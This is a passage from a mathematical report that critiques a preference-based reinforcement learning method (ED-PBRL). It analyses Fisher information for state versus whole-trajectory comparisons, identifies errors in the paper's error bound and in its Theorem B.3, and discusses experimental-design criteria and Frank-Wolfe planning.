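Now suppose that the differences at the steps all point the same way. In each of two steps, trajectory A beats trajectory B by the same feature difference $v$, and the user values that difference at $\theta^* \cdot v = 2$. She picks the better state with probability 0.88, so two state comparisons give

$$2 \times 0.88 \times 0.12\; vv^\top \approx 0.210\,vv^\top.$$

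For the whole trajectories, the feature difference is $2v$ and the gap in value is 4. She picks the better one with probability 0.982, and the information is

$$0.982 \times 0.018 \times (2v)(2v)^\top \approx 0.071\,vv^\top.$$

The state comparisons give about three times as much information. If the user were indifferent to $v$, the order would reverse, with the two state comparisons giving $0.5\,vv^\top$ and the whole-trajectory comparison giving $1\,vv^\top$. Adding the steps together doubles the feature difference, which multiplies the information by four. It also doubles the gap in value, which makes the answer easier to predict and therefore less informative. For an indifferent user, the gap in value is zero, so only the first effect applies.

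The table gives the number that multiplies $vv^\top$ for other gaps, and for runs of six steps as well as two.

| Value gap per step | Chance of picking the better state | Two state comparisons | One comparison of two-step runs | Six state comparisons | One comparison of six-step runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.50 | 9.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.47 | 0.79 | 1.41 | 1.63 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.39 | 0.42 | 1.18 | 0.089 |
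| 2 | 0.88 | 0.21 | 0.071 | 0.63 | 0.0002 |

With $H$ steps, the squared feature difference grows as $H^2$, but the chance that the user picks the worse trajectory shrinks roughly as $e^{-Hz}$, where $z$ is the gap in value per step. The exponential decay eventually outweighs the quadratic growth. In the last row, the six-step trajectories differ in value by 12, so the user picks the worse one about six times in a million. That answer would change the estimate a great deal, but the system will almost certainly never receive it. The answers it does receive could all have been predicted from a rough idea of the user's taste.

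For two-step runs, the protocols give equal information per set when the gap is about 1.06, where the user picks the better state 74% of the time. Measuring information per answer instead favours whole trajectories and raises the break-even gap to about 1.66, where the user picks the better state 84% of the time.

In practice, some differences reinforce each other and others cancel. Suppose the difference at each of the two steps is $v$ or $-v$ with equal probability, independently. Half of the time the steps cancel, and the whole-trajectory comparison gives no information. The other half of the time it gives $1\,vv^\top$ for an indifferent user, so the average is 0.5. Two state comparisons give the same amount, but the user has to answer two questions instead of one. For the user with a gap of 2, the average is 0.035 for the whole-trajectory comparison and 0.210 for two state comparisons.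 So in these examples, the case for state comparisons is strongest when the user has firm preferences.

These numbers all rest on the assumption that the randomness in her choices stays the same size when she judges a longer run. If totals are harder to judge than single moments, her answers about long runs will be less predictable than the table implies, and the information in them will differ too. A system can lose less information by choosing pairs whose totals are close, but it needs an estimate of her weights to find them. Saturation is one reason some published guarantees for trajectory comparisons contain constants that grow rapidly with the total reward.

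### A bound on the estimation error

Schacht and colleagues connect Fisher information to the error of the estimate with a theorem. Let $I(\theta^*)$ be the total information from all the answers, and let $I_\lambda(\theta^*) = I(\theta^*) + \lambda I_d$, where $I_d$ is the identity matrix, so that the second term is the contribution of the ridge penalty. The theorem states that

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat\theta - \theta^*)(\hat\theta - \theta^*)^\top\big] \preceq \frac{1}{(1-r)^4}\, I_\lambda(\theta^*)^{-1}.$$

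$A \preceq B$ means that $u^\top A u \le u^\top B u$ for every vector $u$. If $u$ is the feature difference between two pictures, the theorem bounds the expected squared error in the system's estimate of how much more the user likes one than the other. The constant grows quickly with $r$, a number between 0 and 1. It is about 1.5 for $r = 0.1$, 16 for $r = 0.5$ and 10,000 for $r = 0.9$.

The theorem applies to any list of choices with known feature vectors, which may describe single states, partial prompts or complete trajectories, so it doesn't favour state comparisons. Their advantage in the work of Schacht and colleagues comes at the planning stage, where the information from these comparisons has a form that a system can optimize.

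The theorem rests on two assumptions beyond the logit choice model. One is the limit on the size of the true weights, $\lVert\theta^*\rVert^2 \le 1/\lambda$, which their own simulations violate. The other is that

$$\sqrt{(\hat\theta - \theta^*)^\top I(\theta^*)\,(\hat\theta - \theta^*)} \le r < 1$$

for every set of answers that the user could give. The left side is the distance between the estimate and the truth in the *Fisher norm*, which gives more weight to errors in directions where the data are more informative.

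Schacht and colleagues expect this assumption to hold with high probability once there are enough answers. For a fixed penalty, standard theory suggests otherwise. As answers accumulate, the ordinary distance between $\hat\theta$ and $\theta^*$ shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N}$, but the Fisher norm scales it up in proportion to $\sqrt{N}$, so the two effects cancel. In large samples, the squared Fisher distance follows a chi-squared distribution with mean $d$, the number of features. With two features, it is below 1 only 39% of the time. With 768 features, it is typically near 768, so the distance is about 28. The assumption also has to cover the case in which the user picks the worst option every time, which has a positive probability under the logit model.

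A strong penalty can make the distance smaller, because it keeps the estimate from following the noise in the answers. In fact the assumption can only hold for a biased estimator. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, an error $e$ with Fisher norm at most $r$ satisfies

$$(u \cdot e)^2 \le r^2\, u^\top I(\theta^*)^{-1} u$$

in every direction $u$, as long as $I(\theta^*)$ has an inverse. The expected squared error is then smaller than $I(\theta^*)^{-1}$. The Cramér-Rao bound, a classical result that Schacht and colleagues also cite, says that no unbiased estimator can achieve this.

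The same inequality shows that the theorem adds nothing to its assumption when the penalty is small compared with the information. In that case, $I(\theta^*)^{-1}$ and $I_\lambda(\theta^*)^{-1}$ are nearly the same, so the assumption alone gives a bound with constant $r^2 < 1$, while the theorem's constant is at least 1.

### Three steps of the proof

The proof that Schacht and colleagues give in their February 2026 revision starts by writing the error as

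$$\hat\theta - \theta^* = I_\lambda(\theta_\tau)^{-1} s_\lambda(\theta^*),$$

where $s_\lambda$ is the total score minus $\lambda\theta^*$, the pull of the penalty, and $\theta_\tau$ is some point on the line between $\theta^*$ and $\hat\theta$. This uses the mean value theorem, which guarantees a single such point for a function with one output. The score has $d$ outputs, and each may need a different point. The flaw is easy to fix by replacing $I_\lambda(\theta_\tau)$ with the average of $I_\lambda$ along the line.

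Next, the proof has to show that the information at $\theta_\tau$ is not much less than at $\theta^*$. It does so by treating the negative log-likelihood as *self-concordant*. A function of one variable has this property when its third derivative is small relative to its second:

$$|g'''(t)| \le 2\,g''(t)^{3/2}.$$

For functions of several variables, the condition must hold along every straight line. It limits how quickly the curvature can change and implies that $I(\theta) \succeq (1-\rho)^2 I(\theta^*)$ whenever $\theta$ is at Fisher distance $\rho < 1$ from $\theta^*$.

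The logistic loss is not self-concordant, as Bach (2009) explains in *Self-concordant analysis for logistic regression*. For one comparison, the second derivative is proportional to $p(1-p)$ and the third to $p(1-p)(1-2p)$. As the answer approaches certainty, both shrink at about the same rate, but self-concordance limits the third derivative to a multiple of the second derivative to the power 3/2, which shrinks faster. The condition fails when one option has a probability above about 0.854. In the choice between sunshine and cloud, where one option has a probability of 0.88, the third derivative has size 0.080, which exceeds the limit of 0.068.

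The inequality that the proof needs can also fail. It fails, for example, for one comparison between options that differ by 1 in a single feature, when the true weight is 4 and the estimate is 8. The Fisher distance is 0.53, so self-concordance would guarantee that the information at the estimate is at least 22% of the information at the true weight, but it is actually 1.9%.

Bach replaces the condition with one that the logistic loss does satisfy,

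$$|g'''(t)| \le R\,\lVert v\rVert\,g''(t),$$

where $v$ is the direction of movement and $R$ is the length of the longest feature vector in the data, which for comparisons means the longest feature difference. It leads to the bound

$$I(\theta^* + v) \succeq e^{-R\lVert v\rVert}\,I(\theta^*).$$

In the example, this guarantees that 1.8% remains, which is correct and almost exact. *Condition Number Analysis of Logistic Regression* (2018) extends the condition to other ways of measuring length. Bach's version has the drawback of using ordinary distance. An estimate can be close in the Fisher norm but far away in a direction with little information, and the exponential factor is then tiny.

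Bach's bound implies that the inequality in the original proof step holds if the information in every direction is at least $R^2/4$. The 300 four-way answers in the language-model experiment can't meet this condition, because they provide at most about $0.15R^2$ of information per direction on average over 768 directions.

The ridge penalty is another way to repair the step. *Communication-Efficient Distributed Optimization of Self-Concordant Empirical Loss* (Zhang and Xiao, 2015) proves that adding a penalty makes the logistic loss self-concordant, with a constant that gets worse as the penalty shrinks and no guarantee when the penalty is zero. In this report's notation, a penalty of $\lambda \ge R^2/4$ is enough for the standard condition. Features of length 1 can differ by at most 2, so any $\lambda \ge 1$ would be enough for Schacht and colleagues. But the proof would then have to measure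 distance with $I_\lambda$ instead of $I$, which adds $\lambda\lVert\hat\theta - \theta^*\rVert^2$ to the squared distance. With $\lambda = 100$, the estimate would have to lie within 0.1 of the truth for every possible set of answers. That is implausible for their simulated users, because such a strong penalty pulls the estimate far towards zero.

The last step contains a different kind of error. From the previous step, the proof has an inequality of the form $A \preceq cB$, where $A = I_\lambda(\theta_\tau)^{-1}$, $B = I_\lambda(\theta^*)^{-1}$ and $c = (1-r)^{-2}$. It then applies the inequality on both sides of the matrix $ss^\top$, with $s = s_\lambda(\theta^*)$, to get

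$$A\,ss^\top A \preceq c^2\,B\,ss^\top B.$$

For positive numbers this would be fine. For matrices it is generally false, because $As$ and $Bs$ can point in different directions. Let $cB$ be the identity matrix, let $s = (1, 0)$, and let

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 0.3 \\ 0.3 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The eigenvalues of $A$ are 0.8 and 0.2, so $A \preceq cB$. But $As = (0.5, 0.3)$ and $cBs = (1, 0)$, so in the direction $u = (0, 1)$ the left side is 0.09 and the right side is 0.

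If $A$ were a fixed matrix, the final conclusion would still follow after averaging over the user's answers. But $\theta_\tau$ lies on the way to $\hat\theta$, so $A$ changes with every set of answers and is correlated with $s$. What does survive, if the previous step holds, is a bound on the total error across all directions:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat\theta - \theta^*)^\top I_\lambda(\theta^*)(\hat\theta - \theta^*)\big] \le \frac{d}{(1-r)^4}.$$

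Converting this back into a bound for each direction weakens it by a factor of $d$, which is 768 for their features. The published argument doesn't establish the theorem's conclusion in the cases of interest, though the conclusion could still be true.

### What large-sample theory supports

As information accumulates in every direction, $\hat\theta$ approaches $\theta^*$ and the matrix $A$ approaches $B$. The correlation that spoils the last step then matters less and less. Standard large-sample theory makes this precise and gives the approximation

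$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat\theta - \theta^*)(\hat\theta - \theta^*)^\top\big] \approx I_\lambda(\theta^*)^{-1}\big(I(\theta^*) + \lambda^2\theta^*\theta^{*\top}\big)I_\lambda(\theta^*)^{-1}.$$

In the middle expression, the first term comes from randomness in the answers and the second from the penalty. If $\lVert\theta^*\rVert^2 \le 1/\lambda$, the right side is at most $I_\lambda(\theta^*)^{-1}$. This is the bound of Schacht and colleagues with a constant of 1, without their assumption about the Fisher norm. It requires the logit model to be correct, the answers to be independent and the number of features to stay fixed while the number of answers grows. Under those conditions, a set of questions with more Fisher information leads to a smaller error, whatever the questions are about.

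The approximation doesn't show how many answers are enough. *Finite-sample Analysis of M-estimators using Self-concordance* (2018) addresses this for logistic regression and similar models. If the model is correct and has $d$ features, the large-sample error rate holds once the number of observations is of order $d^2$, multiplied by a factor that depends on how curved the problem is. Under stronger assumptions about the features, the dependence on $d$ becomes nearly linear. Ignoring constants, $d^2$ is 100 for ten features and about 590,000 for 768. Even the linear rate would require more than the 300 answers in the language-model experiment.

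Bach proves a guarantee that holds for any number of answers and doesn't require the choice model to be correct. It concerns how well the fitted model predicts binary answers, measured by the logarithmic loss, and not the weights themselves. If the feature differences and the best weights have length at most 1, the excess loss is, with 90% probability, at most

$$110\sqrt{\frac{\log 80}{n}}$$

after $n$ answers, for a suitable choice of penalty. Guessing at random has a loss of 0.69, and the bound drops below that figure only after about 110,000 answers. Bach acknowledges that general-purpose guarantees of this kind tend to be far more pessimistic than the performance people observe.

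These results bound the error in $\hat\theta$, which can be large even when a personalization system ranks all pictures correctly. Halving every weight, for example, leaves the ranking unchanged. Schacht and colleagues evaluate their estimates by the angle between $\hat\theta$ and $\theta^*$ and by the share of preferences predicted correctly. Neither measure depends on the length of $\hat\theta$. With $\lambda = 100$, the estimate is probably much too short, but it may still point in a useful direction. When the penalty dominates, $\hat\theta$ is roughly proportional to the sum, over all answers, of the chosen option's features minus the average features on the screen. Whether that sum points the right way depends on which options the system showed.

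## Choosing which comparisons to show

A system that generates its own options also controls which questions the user gets. If every prompt it writes names watercolour at step 2, no number of answers will show whether the user likes watercolour. *Optimal experimental design* is the branch of statistics concerned with planning measurements to learn as much as possible about unknown quantities. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical overview of the field, treats the choice of comparisons as a design problem that involves deciding what to ask and which annotator to ask. With a single user, the system only has to decide what to ask.

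Schacht and colleagues' method, ED-PBRL, plans its questions before the user answers any. It computes $K$ policies, one for each option in a comparison, runs each $T$ times, and shows the user the results side by side. State comparisons make this planning problem small enough to compute. The derivation uses an approximation that is rough for users with strong preferences, and one of its theorems contains an error.

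### Planning policies instead of trajectories

Choosing the most informative trajectories directly is typically NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every case in reasonable time. In the prompt-building task, the planner would have to choose 200 of the more than $10^{17}$ possible prompts to fill 50 sets of four. Researchers in experimental design usually avoid this problem by choosing the probabilities with which experiments occur, to maximize the information they yield on average.

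In ED-PBRL, the probabilities come from the policies. Let $s_h^q$ be the state that policy $\pi_q$ reaches at step $h$, and let $I(s^1,\dots,s^K;\theta)$ be the Fisher information of one choice among $K$ states. The expected information from $T$ sets is

$$I_\lambda(\pi_1,\dots,\pi_K;\theta) = T\sum_{h=1}^{H}\mathbb{E}\big[I(s_h^1,\dots,s_h^K;\theta)\big] + \lambda I_d,$$

where the last term comes from the ridge penalty. The $K$ runs are independent of each other.

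The plan fixes only the average, so the questions the user sees may be more or less informative than planned. *Active Exploration via Experiment Design in Markov Chains* (2022), which plans experiments for a single policy, reduces this gap by adjusting each new policy to the trajectories already run. The states visited then approach the planned proportions faster than under repeated sampling from one fixed policy, which is what ED-PBRL does in its basic form.

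### Visitation measures

The expectation above is still over sets of $K$ complete trajectories. To simplify it, Schacht and colleagues use the *visitation measure* $d_q^h(s)$, the probability that policy $\pi_q$ is in state $s$ at step $h$.

Suppose a policy starts with "a harbour" or "a wheat field", each with probability 0.5. It then adds "in watercolour" with probability 0.8 after the harbour and 0.4 after the wheat field, and otherwise adds "as a photograph". Its visitation measure at step 2 is

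$$0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times 0.4 = 0.6$$

for watercolour and 0.4 for the photograph. These two numbers leave out which subject tends to go with which medium.

Lemma B.2 of Schacht and colleagues shows that state comparisons don't need the missing details. For any function $f$ of $K$ states at the same step,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{trajectories}}\big[f(s_h^1,\dots,s_h^K)\big] = \sum_{s_1,\dots,s_K} d_1^h(s_1)\cdots d_K^h(s_K)\, f(s_1,\dots,s_K).$$

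The proof uses the independence of the runs, which makes the probability of a set of trajectories the product of their individual probabilities. Adding up the probabilities of all trajectories of policy $q$ that pass through $s_q$ at step $h$ gives $d_q^h(s_q)$, and everything that happened before or after that step drops out. The lemma applies to the whole objective because the information from separate answers adds up, so the total is a sum of terms that each involve a single step.

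This replaces an enormous number of trajectory probabilities with one variable per policy and state, about 20,000 in total for four policies and 5,000 phrases. The variables can't take arbitrary values. Let $d^h(s,a)$ be the probability of being in state $s$ at step $h$ and taking action $a$. The probability of arriving in a state must equal the probability of leaving it:

$$\sum_a d^{h+1}(s',a) = \sum_{s,a} d^h(s,a)\,P(s' \mid s,a).$$

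These constraints are linear, so the average of two valid visitation measures is also valid. Flipping a coin before each run to decide which of two policies to follow produces this average. The valid measures therefore form a convex set, which matters for the optimization later.

Two obstacles remain. The sum in the lemma still has one term for every combination of $K$ states, which is about 480 billion terms for four policies and 833 phrases per step. The information also depends on the unknown $\theta$, because to compute it the planner would need to know how likely the user is to pick each option.

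### Replacing the unknown choice probabilities

Because $\theta$ is unknown, designers who use Fisher information typically plug in a current estimate or average over a posterior distribution, according to *Eliciting Von Neumann-Morgenstern utility from discrete choices with response error* (2026). The paper's own design criterion is defined without $\theta$. ED-PBRL removes $\theta$ with the *uniform-choice approximation*, which replaces every choice probability with $1/K$.

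Schacht and colleagues justify it as an average over users. Suppose the planner's prior is symmetric, so that $\theta$ and $-\theta$ are equally likely. For every user who picks B over A with probability 0.88, there is an equally likely user who picks B with probability 0.12, so the mean of $p$ is exactly 1/2.

However, the information in a choice between two options depends on $p(1-p)$, and averaging $p$ first gives a different result:

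$$\mathbb{E}[p(1-p)] = \mathbb{E}[p] - \mathbb{E}[p^2] = \tfrac14 - \operatorname{Var}(p).$$

The approximation leaves out the variance term. It is accurate when the planner predicts that users will be nearly indifferent, and overstates the information when they are likely to have firm preferences one way or the other. The table shows the size of the error when the gap in value between two options is normally distributed with mean zero.

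| Standard deviation of the value gap | Mean of $p$ | Mean of $p(1-p)$ | Share of the assumed 1/4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.250 | 100% |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.207 | 83% |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.151 | 61% |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.091 | 36% |

The approximation overstates how informative questions are, and it does so most when the options' features are far apart, because the value gap then tends to be larger. The planner therefore favours these questions too much. If the approximation overstated all questions by the same factor, it would have little effect on which ones the planner prefers. Suppose there is one feature, whose weight has a standard deviation of 2. Under the approximation, a pair that differs by 2 in this feature looks four times as informative as a pair that differs by 1, but on average it is only 2.4 times as informative.

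With more than two options, a symmetric prior doesn't even make the average choice probabilities equal. For example, if three options have feature values −1, 0 and 1, and a user's weight is either 2 or −2, both kinds of user pick the middle option only 12% of the time. Schacht and colleagues acknowledge that $1/K$ is only approximate for $K > 2$ and consider it reasonable when the options are diverse or symmetric, but the options in this example are both diverse and symmetric.

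A plan can lose more information this way when the user's preferences are stronger. For two options whose values differ by at most $B$, the true information is at least $4p(1-p)$ times the assumed amount, where $p$ is the choice probability at a gap of $B$. This fraction is 42% for $B = 2$ and under 3% for $B = 5$, and it keeps shrinking exponentially as $B$ grows. Schacht and colleagues criticize a competing guarantee for containing a constant that is typically exponential in the size of the reward parameter, but a worst-case guarantee for their own plan would contain a similar constant if it were measured in true information. Their simulated users are a mild case because weights and features of length 1 limit value gaps to 2.

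They also suggest an adaptive version, in which the system collects a batch of answers, updates $\hat\theta$ and uses estimated choice probabilities to plan the next batch. This would make the information estimates more realistic. But the estimated probabilities depend on all $K$ options at once, so the simplification in the next step would no longer apply. The estimates also introduce errors. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, researchers have not fully studied how good such local approximations are when the reward model is nonlinear or a deep network.

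### The closed form

When all choice probabilities are $1/K$, the information in one answer is the covariance matrix of the $K$ feature vectors on the screen. Theorem B.3 gives a formula for its expected value at step $h$:

$$\tilde I_h = \Phi^\top\left(\frac1K\sum_{q=1}^{K}\operatorname{diag}(d_q^h) - \bar d^h(\bar d^h)^\top\right)\Phi, \qquad \bar d^h = \frac1K\sum_{q=1}^{K} d_q^h.$$

Each row of $\Phi$ contains the features of one state, and $\operatorname{diag}(d)$ is the matrix with the entries of $d$ on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The calculation now uses vectors with one entry per state instead of a sum over 480 billion combinations.

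The average of the diagonal matrices is $\operatorname{diag}(\bar d^h)$, so $\tilde I_h$ is the covariance matrix of the features of a state drawn from the average visitation measure $\bar d^h$. It measures how widely the features are spread across the pooled states that all $K$ policies visit at step $h$. For a single feature that is 1 for warm phrases and 0 for the rest, $\tilde I_h$ equals $m(1-m)$, where $m$ is the overall share of warm phrases. This is largest when half the phrases are warm.

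### Turning the matrix into a number

Comparing plans requires a single number, but $\tilde I = T\sum_h \tilde I_h + \lambda I_d$ is a matrix. One plan may give more information about warmth and another about painted looks. Three standard criteria reduce the matrix to a number in different ways.

An *A-design* minimizes $\operatorname{Tr}(\tilde I^{-1})$, the sum of the approximate variances of the estimated weights. A *V-design* minimizes $\operatorname{Tr}(V\tilde I^{-1})$, where the matrix $V$ specifies which errors matter. A *D-design* maximizes the determinant of $\tilde I$, which minimizes the volume of the region of plausible weight vectors.

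Suppose plan 1 gives 10 units of information about warmth and 1 about painted looks, while plan 2 gives 3 units about each. Neither gives any information about combinations of the two, so the variance of each estimate is the reciprocal of the information about it.

| Criterion | Plan 1 | Plan 2 | Better plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: sum of variances (lower is better) | 1.10 | 0.67 | Plan 2 |
| V, counting only warmth (lower is better) | 0.10 | 0.33 | Plan 1 |
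| D: determinant (higher is better) | 10 | 9 | Plan 1 |

Errors that never change a ranking are harmless in a system that has to rank pictures, which is the reason to use a V-design. Schacht and colleagues use one in their main experiments. In the detailed specification, they build $V$ from the feature differences between phrases of the same category, such as two kinds of lighting, so the design targets the comparisons that the finished model will have to make. *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges* (2026) similarly weights each error in the reward by how much it would change the resulting policy.

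### Why the objective is concave

Theorem 5.1 shows that the planning objective is concave in the visitation measures, so any plan that small changes cannot improve is the best plan overall.

The proof rests on a fact about covariance. Mix two distributions with means $m_1$ and $m_2$ in proportions $\alpha$ and $1-\alpha$. The covariance of the mixture is the weighted average of the two covariances plus

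$$\alpha(1-\alpha)(m_1-m_2)(m_1-m_2)^\top.$$

This extra term is nonnegative in every direction, so a mixture of distributions has at least as much spread as the average of their separate spreads. The same holds for the sum over steps. The theorem also requires a criterion that is concave and never decreases when information increases. All three designs satisfy this when written as quantities to maximize, for example $-\operatorname{Tr}(V\tilde I^{-1})$ for the V-design or $\log\det \tilde I$ for the D-design. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) proves the same kind of concavity for an information matrix that depends on a policy.

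### Frank-Wolfe: planning by repeated reinforcement learning

The *Frank-Wolfe algorithm* maximizes a concave function over a convex set by solving a series of linear problems. At each step, it makes a linear approximation of the objective at the current plan, finds the valid plan that maximizes this approximation, and moves part of the way towards that plan.

A linear function of a visitation measure has the form $\sum_h\sum_s d^h(s)\,r_h(s)$, which is the expected return of a policy when the reward is $r_h(s)$. Each linear problem is therefore an ordinary reinforcement learning problem with a known reward, which any standard method, such as value iteration, can solve. This reward measures how much an extra visit to a state would improve the plan, rather than how much the user likes that state.

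Working out the gradient gives, up to constants that don't affect the best policy,

$$r_h(s) = (\phi(s)-m_h)^\top G\,(\phi(s)-m_h).$$

Here $m_h$ is the average feature vector at step $h$ under the current plan, and $G$ is $\tilde I^{-1}$ for a D-design and $\tilde I^{-1}V\tilde I^{-1}$ for a V-design. A state's reward is high if its features are far from the current average, especially in directions about which the plan provides little information.

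A one-step D-design with the three phrases from earlier illustrates the algorithm. The features are (1, 0) for sunshine, (0, 1) for watercolour and (0, 0) for cloud. There is no ridge penalty, and $T = 1$. The starting plan shows the phrases in proportions 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.

| Iteration | Sunshine | Watercolour | Cloud | Determinant | Phrase with the highest reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.200 | 0.0300 | Cloud (4.0) |
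| 1 | 0.417 | 0.250 | 0.333 | 0.0347 | Watercolour (3.0) |
| 2 | 0.370 | 0.333 | 0.296 | 0.0366 | Cloud (2.4) |

At the start, the rewards are 1 for sunshine, 2.3 for watercolour and 4 for cloud, so the solution to the linear problem is to show cloud every time. The algorithm then tries mixtures of the old plan and this new one, and the determinant is highest when the new plan's share is 1/6. The next iteration adds watercolour. The proportions approach one third each, where the determinant is 0.0370 and every phrase has a reward of 2.

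The final reward equals $d$, the number of features. This follows from a classical theorem by Kiefer and Wolfowitz, which *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* also uses. The theorem implies that a D-design is optimal exactly when no option has a reward above $d$, so for a one-step design without a penalty, the algorithm can stop when this condition holds.

In a task with several steps, an agent may have to pass through less valuable states to reach a valuable one, and reinforcement learning takes this into account. In the prompt task, every phrase on a step's list is available regardless of earlier choices, so reinforcement learning reduces to picking the phrase with the highest reward at each step.

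After $n$ iterations, the plan's score is within $2C_f/(n+2)$ of the best possible score. The constant $C_f$ measures how sharply the objective curves, and Schacht and colleagues don't calculate it for their problem. They run 100 iterations, and planning for about 5,000 phrases takes around ten minutes on one A100 graphics processor. Their pseudocode starts from visitation measures that are all zero, which no policy can produce. Strictly, the guarantee requires starting from the visitation measures of an actual policy, which can be any policy.

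The last step turns the visitation measures back into policies. In each state, the policy picks action $a$ with probability proportional to $d(s,a)$.

### A missing term in Theorem B.3

The formula in Theorem B.3 is not quite the expected information, even if every choice probability is $1/K$. The error remains in the second and most recent version, which Schacht and colleagues submitted in February 2026. The correction below is a direct calculation from their definitions, not a published result.

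The information in one answer includes the products $\phi(s_q)\phi(s_{q'})^\top$ for all pairs of runs, including each run paired with itself. The proof replaces the expectation of every product with the product of the expectations, on the grounds that the runs are independent. This is correct for two different runs, but a run is not independent of itself. For $q = q'$, the replacement leaves out $C_q$, the covariance matrix of the features that policy $q$ shows at that step. The exact value is therefore

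$$I_h^{\text{exact}} = \tilde I_h - \frac{1}{K^2}\sum_{q=1}^{K} C_q.$$

Suppose two policies show a warm phrase with probabilities $a$ and $b$ and otherwise show a cool one, and a feature is 1 for warm phrases and 0 for cool ones. If the user is equally likely to pick either option, an answer gives 1/4 unit of information when the phrases differ and none when they match. The phrases differ with probability $a(1-b) + b(1-a)$, so the exact expected information is $(a+b-2ab)/4$.

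| $a$ | $b$ | Exact value | Formula in Theorem B.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| 1 | 0 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/8 | 1/4 |
| 0 | 1/2 | 1/8 | 3/16 |

In the third row, both policies choose at random, and half of the questions compare two warm phrases or two cool ones. The formula treats those questions as informative, although they aren't.

The exact value is also not concave. The third plan is the average of the first two, so concavity would require its value to be at least 1/4, but its exact value is 1/8. Theorem 5.1 holds for the formula but doesn't extend to the exact expected information, and Frank-Wolfe approaches the global optimum of the formula.

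The damage is limited, and another result in the paper shows why. Lemma B.4 splits the formula into the spread within the policies and the differences between them:

$$\tilde I_h = \frac1K\sum_{q=1}^{K} C_q + \frac{1}{K^2}\sum_{i<j}(m_i-m_j)(m_i-m_j)^\top,$$

where $m_i$ is now the average feature vector of policy $i$ at step $h$. Subtracting the missing term multiplies the first part by $1 - 1/K$ and leaves the second unchanged. Neither part is negative in any direction, so

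$$\left(1-\frac1K\right)\tilde I_h \preceq I_h^{\text{exact}} \preceq \tilde I_h.$$

These inequalities still hold after summing over steps and adding the ridge penalty. If a plan maximizes the formula under the chosen criterion, its exact information is therefore at least $1-1/K$ of the formula's value for that plan, and no other plan's exact information scores higher than that value. For an A- or V-design, the plan's error score $\operatorname{Tr}(VI^{-1})$ is at most $K/(K-1)$ times the lowest achievable score, which is twice the minimum for two options and 4/3 of it for four. These results still assume uniform choices.

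The error also undermines Schacht and colleagues' conclusion about diversity. They interpret the second part of Lemma B.4 as rewarding policies that differ from each other, but the formula depends only on the average visitation measure. If two policies become more alike while their average stays the same, the spread within them grows by exactly as much as the difference between them shrinks. In the table, a pair of opposite policies and a pair of identical random ones both score 1/4.

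This affects the algorithm too. In the pseudocode, all $K$ policies start from the same visitation measures and get the same Frank-Wolfe reward, because the reward depends only on the average. They therefore stay identical unless the policy search breaks ties differently. If they are identical, the exact information is $1 - 1/K$ times the formula's value, the lowest the inequality allows. The text version, which trains language models instead of using Frank-Wolfe, avoids the problem because it computes the covariance from actual sets of $K$ prompts.

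Two simple repairs are possible. The first is to plan a single policy and run it $K$ times per set. The exact information from the answers is then $1-1/K$ times the formula at every step, so it is concave and Frank-Wolfe can find its true optimum. The second is to keep the planned average but divide it among policies that differ as much as possible. In the example, one policy would always show a warm phrase and the other a cool one, which doubles the information compared with two random policies. With four options, the gain is at most a third.

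A planner could also avoid the problem by choosing the probability of each complete question instead of $K$ independent policies. The expected information is linear in those probabilities, so the exact problem is convex. *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges* has a similar structure, with an information matrix that is affine (linear plus a constant) in the design. In the prompt task, though, the planner would again have to consider the 480 billion combinations at each step.

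### Why whole trajectories break the reduction

Lemma B.2 requires all the states in a question to come from the same step. A whole-trajectory comparison involves every step at once. With additive features, the information depends on

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\phi(\tau)\phi(\tau)^\top\big] = \sum_{h=1}^{H}\sum_{h'=1}^{H}\mathbb{E}\big[\phi(s_h)\phi(s_{h'})^\top\big].$$

The terms with $h \ne h'$ depend on which states occur together in the same run, and visitation measures don't record this.

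Two steps and one 0/1 feature are enough to show the difference. Each of three policies starts with a warm phrase (1) or a cool one (0), with equal probability. At step 2, the first policy repeats the same kind, the second draws again at random, and the third switches to the other kind. All three show a warm phrase half the time at each step, so they have the same visitation measures over phrases. The table gives the information when both runs in a set come from the same policy and the user picks each option with probability 1/2.

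| Policy | Possible totals | Variance of the total | Two state comparisons | One whole-trajectory comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat | 0 or 2 | 1 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Redraw | 0, 1 or 2 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Switch | always 1 | 0 | 1/4 | 0 |

The three policies are equally informative for state comparisons. For whole-trajectory comparisons, the first is twice as informative as the second, and the third provides no information because the differences cancel. A planner that uses only the visitation measures can't distinguish between the three.

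The final step of ED-PBRL can determine this choice unintentionally. Suppose the plan mixes a policy that always picks warm phrases with one that always picks cool ones. Choosing between them by coin flip before each run would give the "repeat" policy. In the prompt task, however, the extracted policy depends only on the step number, so it draws a new phrase at random at each step and becomes the "redraw" policy. This doesn't change the expected information from state comparisons, but it halves the information from comparing whole prompts.

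Including the full history in the state restores the missing information. The visitation measure at the last step is then a distribution over complete trajectories, and the covariance formula is concave in that distribution for the same reason as before. Whole-trajectory planning can therefore still be a convex problem, but with one variable for each of the $10^{17}$ prompts.

Frank-Wolfe can't easily get around this, because its inner problem becomes much harder. The reward for a trajectory is now

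$$(\phi(\tau)-m)^\top G\,(\phi(\tau)-m),$$

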